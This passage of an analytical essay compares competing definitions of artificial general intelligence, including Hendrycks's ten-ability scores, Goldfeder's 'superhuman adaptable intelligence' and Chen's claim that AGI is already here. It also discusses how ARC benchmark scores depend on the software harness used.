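One alternative is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, but a single zero would then reduce GPT-5's total to zero. That seems too harsh. Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form most new memories after brain surgery in 1953, could still hold a conversation and scored normally on intelligence tests.

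The choice of abilities also matters. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks's team left out six abilities on psychologist Kevin McGrew's longer list, including touch, smell and control of movement. The team kept sight and hearing, so a blind professor would lose most of the ten points for visual processing. The test therefore partly measures how closely a system resembles a typical educated adult, but a mind could be just as general without resembling one.

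*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on Morris's levels, argues that existing tests still miss parts of human cognition and lack reliable comparisons with people. Its own list of abilities will raise the same question of which ones a general mind needs.

Seven months before Hendrycks's definition appeared, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, called AGI "much vaguer and less useful" than specific dangerous abilities, such as expertise in virology. They expected machines to master calculus before learning to drive, with no clear point at which they would become AGI. The ten scores in the definition make the idea less vague, but the threshold for AGI is still a choice.

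### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a useful definition of AGI must pass three tests, and that none of the popular ones does:

- **Feasibility.** It must be possible to build the system. They fail Legg and Hutter's measure, which covers every computable environment, and a definition they attribute to Morris's team, which requires high performance on a wide range of tasks.
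- **Consistency.** A definition that uses the word "general" must describe something truly general. They fail Chollet, Hendrycks and Hassabis here, because all three use the range of human abilities.
- **Assessability.** There must be a clear way to measure progress. They fail OpenAI's definition because a tester would have to check an ever-growing list of jobs.

The third test is reasonable, and Morris and colleagues admit that they still need a standard set of tasks. But no definition can pass both of the first two, because nobody could build a machine that does every task, and one that does fewer wouldn't count as general. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore didn't need to examine any particular definition to reach their result, since it follows from reading "general" as "universal".

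Few of the people criticised for using "general" to mean "universal" do so. Chollet explicitly rejects universal intelligence as a goal, and Morris and colleagues ask only for most cognitive tasks. The objection works better against *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), which defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire skills in any domain, given enough time and information. Taken literally, that is close to universality in principle, which no experiment has shown that people have.

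The objection that no system could feasibly meet the definition from Morris's team is also weak. A company with thousands of specialists, and someone to send each task to the right one, can already perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult. Goldfeder and colleagues would call this a combination of specialists, and they recommend combining specialised systems where necessary. But if the combination counts as one system, it meets the standard they call infeasible.

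Critics of the idea that humans are fully general have a stronger practical argument. If researchers accept that idea, they may aim to copy human abilities and neglect useful tasks that people can't do. For example, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, a task that isn't among the ten abilities of a well-educated adult.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence* (SAI), which can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly it learns. They think the best route is to have machines learn from unlabelled data and build internal models of how the world works, but the definition doesn't require either.

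They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones because unrelated tasks can interfere with each other when one network learns them all. For example, they argue that one AI should fold proteins and a different one should fold laundry.

This slogan is hard to reconcile with their definition. A system that can learn to beat people at any human task needs at least the breadth of a person. Morris and colleagues quote Murray Shanahan's 2015 description of AGI as AI that can learn "as broad a range of tasks as a human". SAI requires the same breadth and a higher standard of performance.

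Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that one learner might produce many specialists, such as one for proteins and another for laundry. In Chollet's theory, an "intelligent system" likewise generates a separate "skill program" for each task. However narrow the skill programs are, the system that generates them is general in the ordinary sense.

SAI also has trouble meeting the criteria that Goldfeder and colleagues apply to other definitions. Read literally, it isn't feasible, because nothing can beat a person who plays noughts and crosses perfectly. Changing "exceed" to "match or exceed" would fix this. More seriously, they criticise Chollet for measuring machines against humans, but nobody could tell whether a system exceeds humans without making that comparison. "Any task humans can do" is also an even longer list than the paid jobs in OpenAI's definition.

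One answer is that testers should measure how fast a system learns instead of checking its skills one by one. Testers would still have to choose which tasks to use and how to measure speed. AlphaGo Zero took only three days to learn Go, but it played millions of games in that time, so it learned extremely slowly relative to the amount of practice. More computers would reduce the number of days without making the program any better at learning from each game. Chollet's formula avoids this problem by counting experience instead of time.

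The requirement that tasks outside the human range be useful raises another difficulty. Goldfeder and colleagues say they have not yet defined "utility". They mention economic value and social agreement as options, and call the choice largely irrelevant to their argument. But two laboratories could agree on everything a system can learn and still disagree about whether it is an SAI, if only one thinks bat-like echolocation is worth having. Choosing economic value would also bring back the restriction to paid work that Goldfeder and colleagues object to in OpenAI's definition. Chollet, too, considers the value of a range of tasks subjective, but he asks the tester to state the range first.

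The objections to AGI therefore apply to SAI too. SAI's emphasis on learning is still valuable, since a list of fixed skills is little help in predicting how a machine will cope with a new one. Before Goldfeder and colleagues proposed a new target, *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) had urged the field to give up AGI as its main goal.

### The claim that AGI is already here

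In a February 2026 comment in Nature, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor universality, since no person has either. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

Chen and colleagues consider three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes in an article for the University of California. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues say the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to demand the third.

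Chen and colleagues are right that a machine shouldn't have to meet a standard of universality that every human fails. It is less clear that we can judge machines by the evidence we use for people. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also remember a conversation from last week, so the medal is evidence of much more than mathematical ability. GPT-5's scores show that a machine can have the mathematical ability without the memory. Chen and colleagues draw on evidence from many fields, which helps, but the olympiad and PhD problems all test what a system can do today, not how well it would learn a new job over several months.

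One published reply, the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term to which people have attached many extra requirements, such as autonomy and economic value. Someone could accept that a language model is artificial and has general intelligence, yet deny that it is what OpenAI promised to build. *Turing cycles* also argues that the question itself is the bigger problem.

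Goldfeder and colleagues reply that language isn't enough. They cite Steve Wozniak's *coffee test*, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee, and remark that human intelligence adapts well to new environments. This fits badly with their claim that people are not general in any meaningful way. The coffee test also measures physical ability as well as intelligence, since a paralysed person could know exactly how to make the coffee but be unable to do it. Morris's and Hendrycks's teams both leave out physical tasks for similar reasons.

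The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that our tests are good enough to settle such claims. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and suggests studying it with the methods psychologists developed for babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the right answers with his hoof, but a psychologist found that he was reading the questioner's body language, not doing the arithmetic people thought they were testing.

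### One model, two scores

AI results on the ARC tests raise the same worry. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that the best models score near the maximum on the original puzzles, and asks whether they have learned the rules. Someone who works out that colours drip downwards in a puzzle can also spot a grid that breaks the rule. *PotARCin* tests whether models can likewise reuse a rule on closely related problems.

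Systems with similar scores can also differ greatly in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* compared the costs of systems with similar accuracy and found that their efficiency could differ more than a thousandfold. Chollet defines efficiency relative to priors and experience rather than money, but this finding is still a reason not to treat equal scores as equal intelligence in his sense.

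The score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, depended heavily on its *harness*. This is the software that shows a model each screen, passes on its moves and manages what it can see of earlier play. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The Foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models, and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

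Even the higher score would settle little under most definitions:

| Definition | What it demands | What a near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Efficient learning across the human range of tasks | Efficient learning of one kind of game |
| OpenAI's charter | Better performance than people at most paid work | Very little |
| Morris and colleagues | At least median skilled performance on most cognitive tasks | Success at one of many tasks |
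| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks for all ten abilities | A few more points for reasoning |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Ability to learn to beat people at any human task | Quick learning of some unfamiliar games |
| Chen and colleagues | Broad competence at a human level | Further support for a claim they had already made |

Hendrycks and colleagues class the ARC tests as tests of on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 already had seven of the ten points for that ability, so a model that differed from it only in on-the-spot reasoning could score at most three points higher. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of definitions and likewise finds that whether a system counts as AGI depends on which family is used.

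The gap between Astra's two scores also raises the question of what counts as the system, which most definitions ignore. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area compensates for a weakness in another. Their main example is giving a model a very long record of earlier text because it can't store new memories. OpenAI's context features may have done something similar for Astra. If so, the lower score is a better measure of the model itself, and the higher score is a better measure of the model combined with its software.

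People rely on external aids too. A person who can hold only four things in mind can solve much harder problems with a notebook, and we don't usually consider them less intelligent for using it. But a comparison between people and machines should state which aids each was allowed to use, and a definition of AGI should say whether the term applies to the model alone or to the model with its aids.
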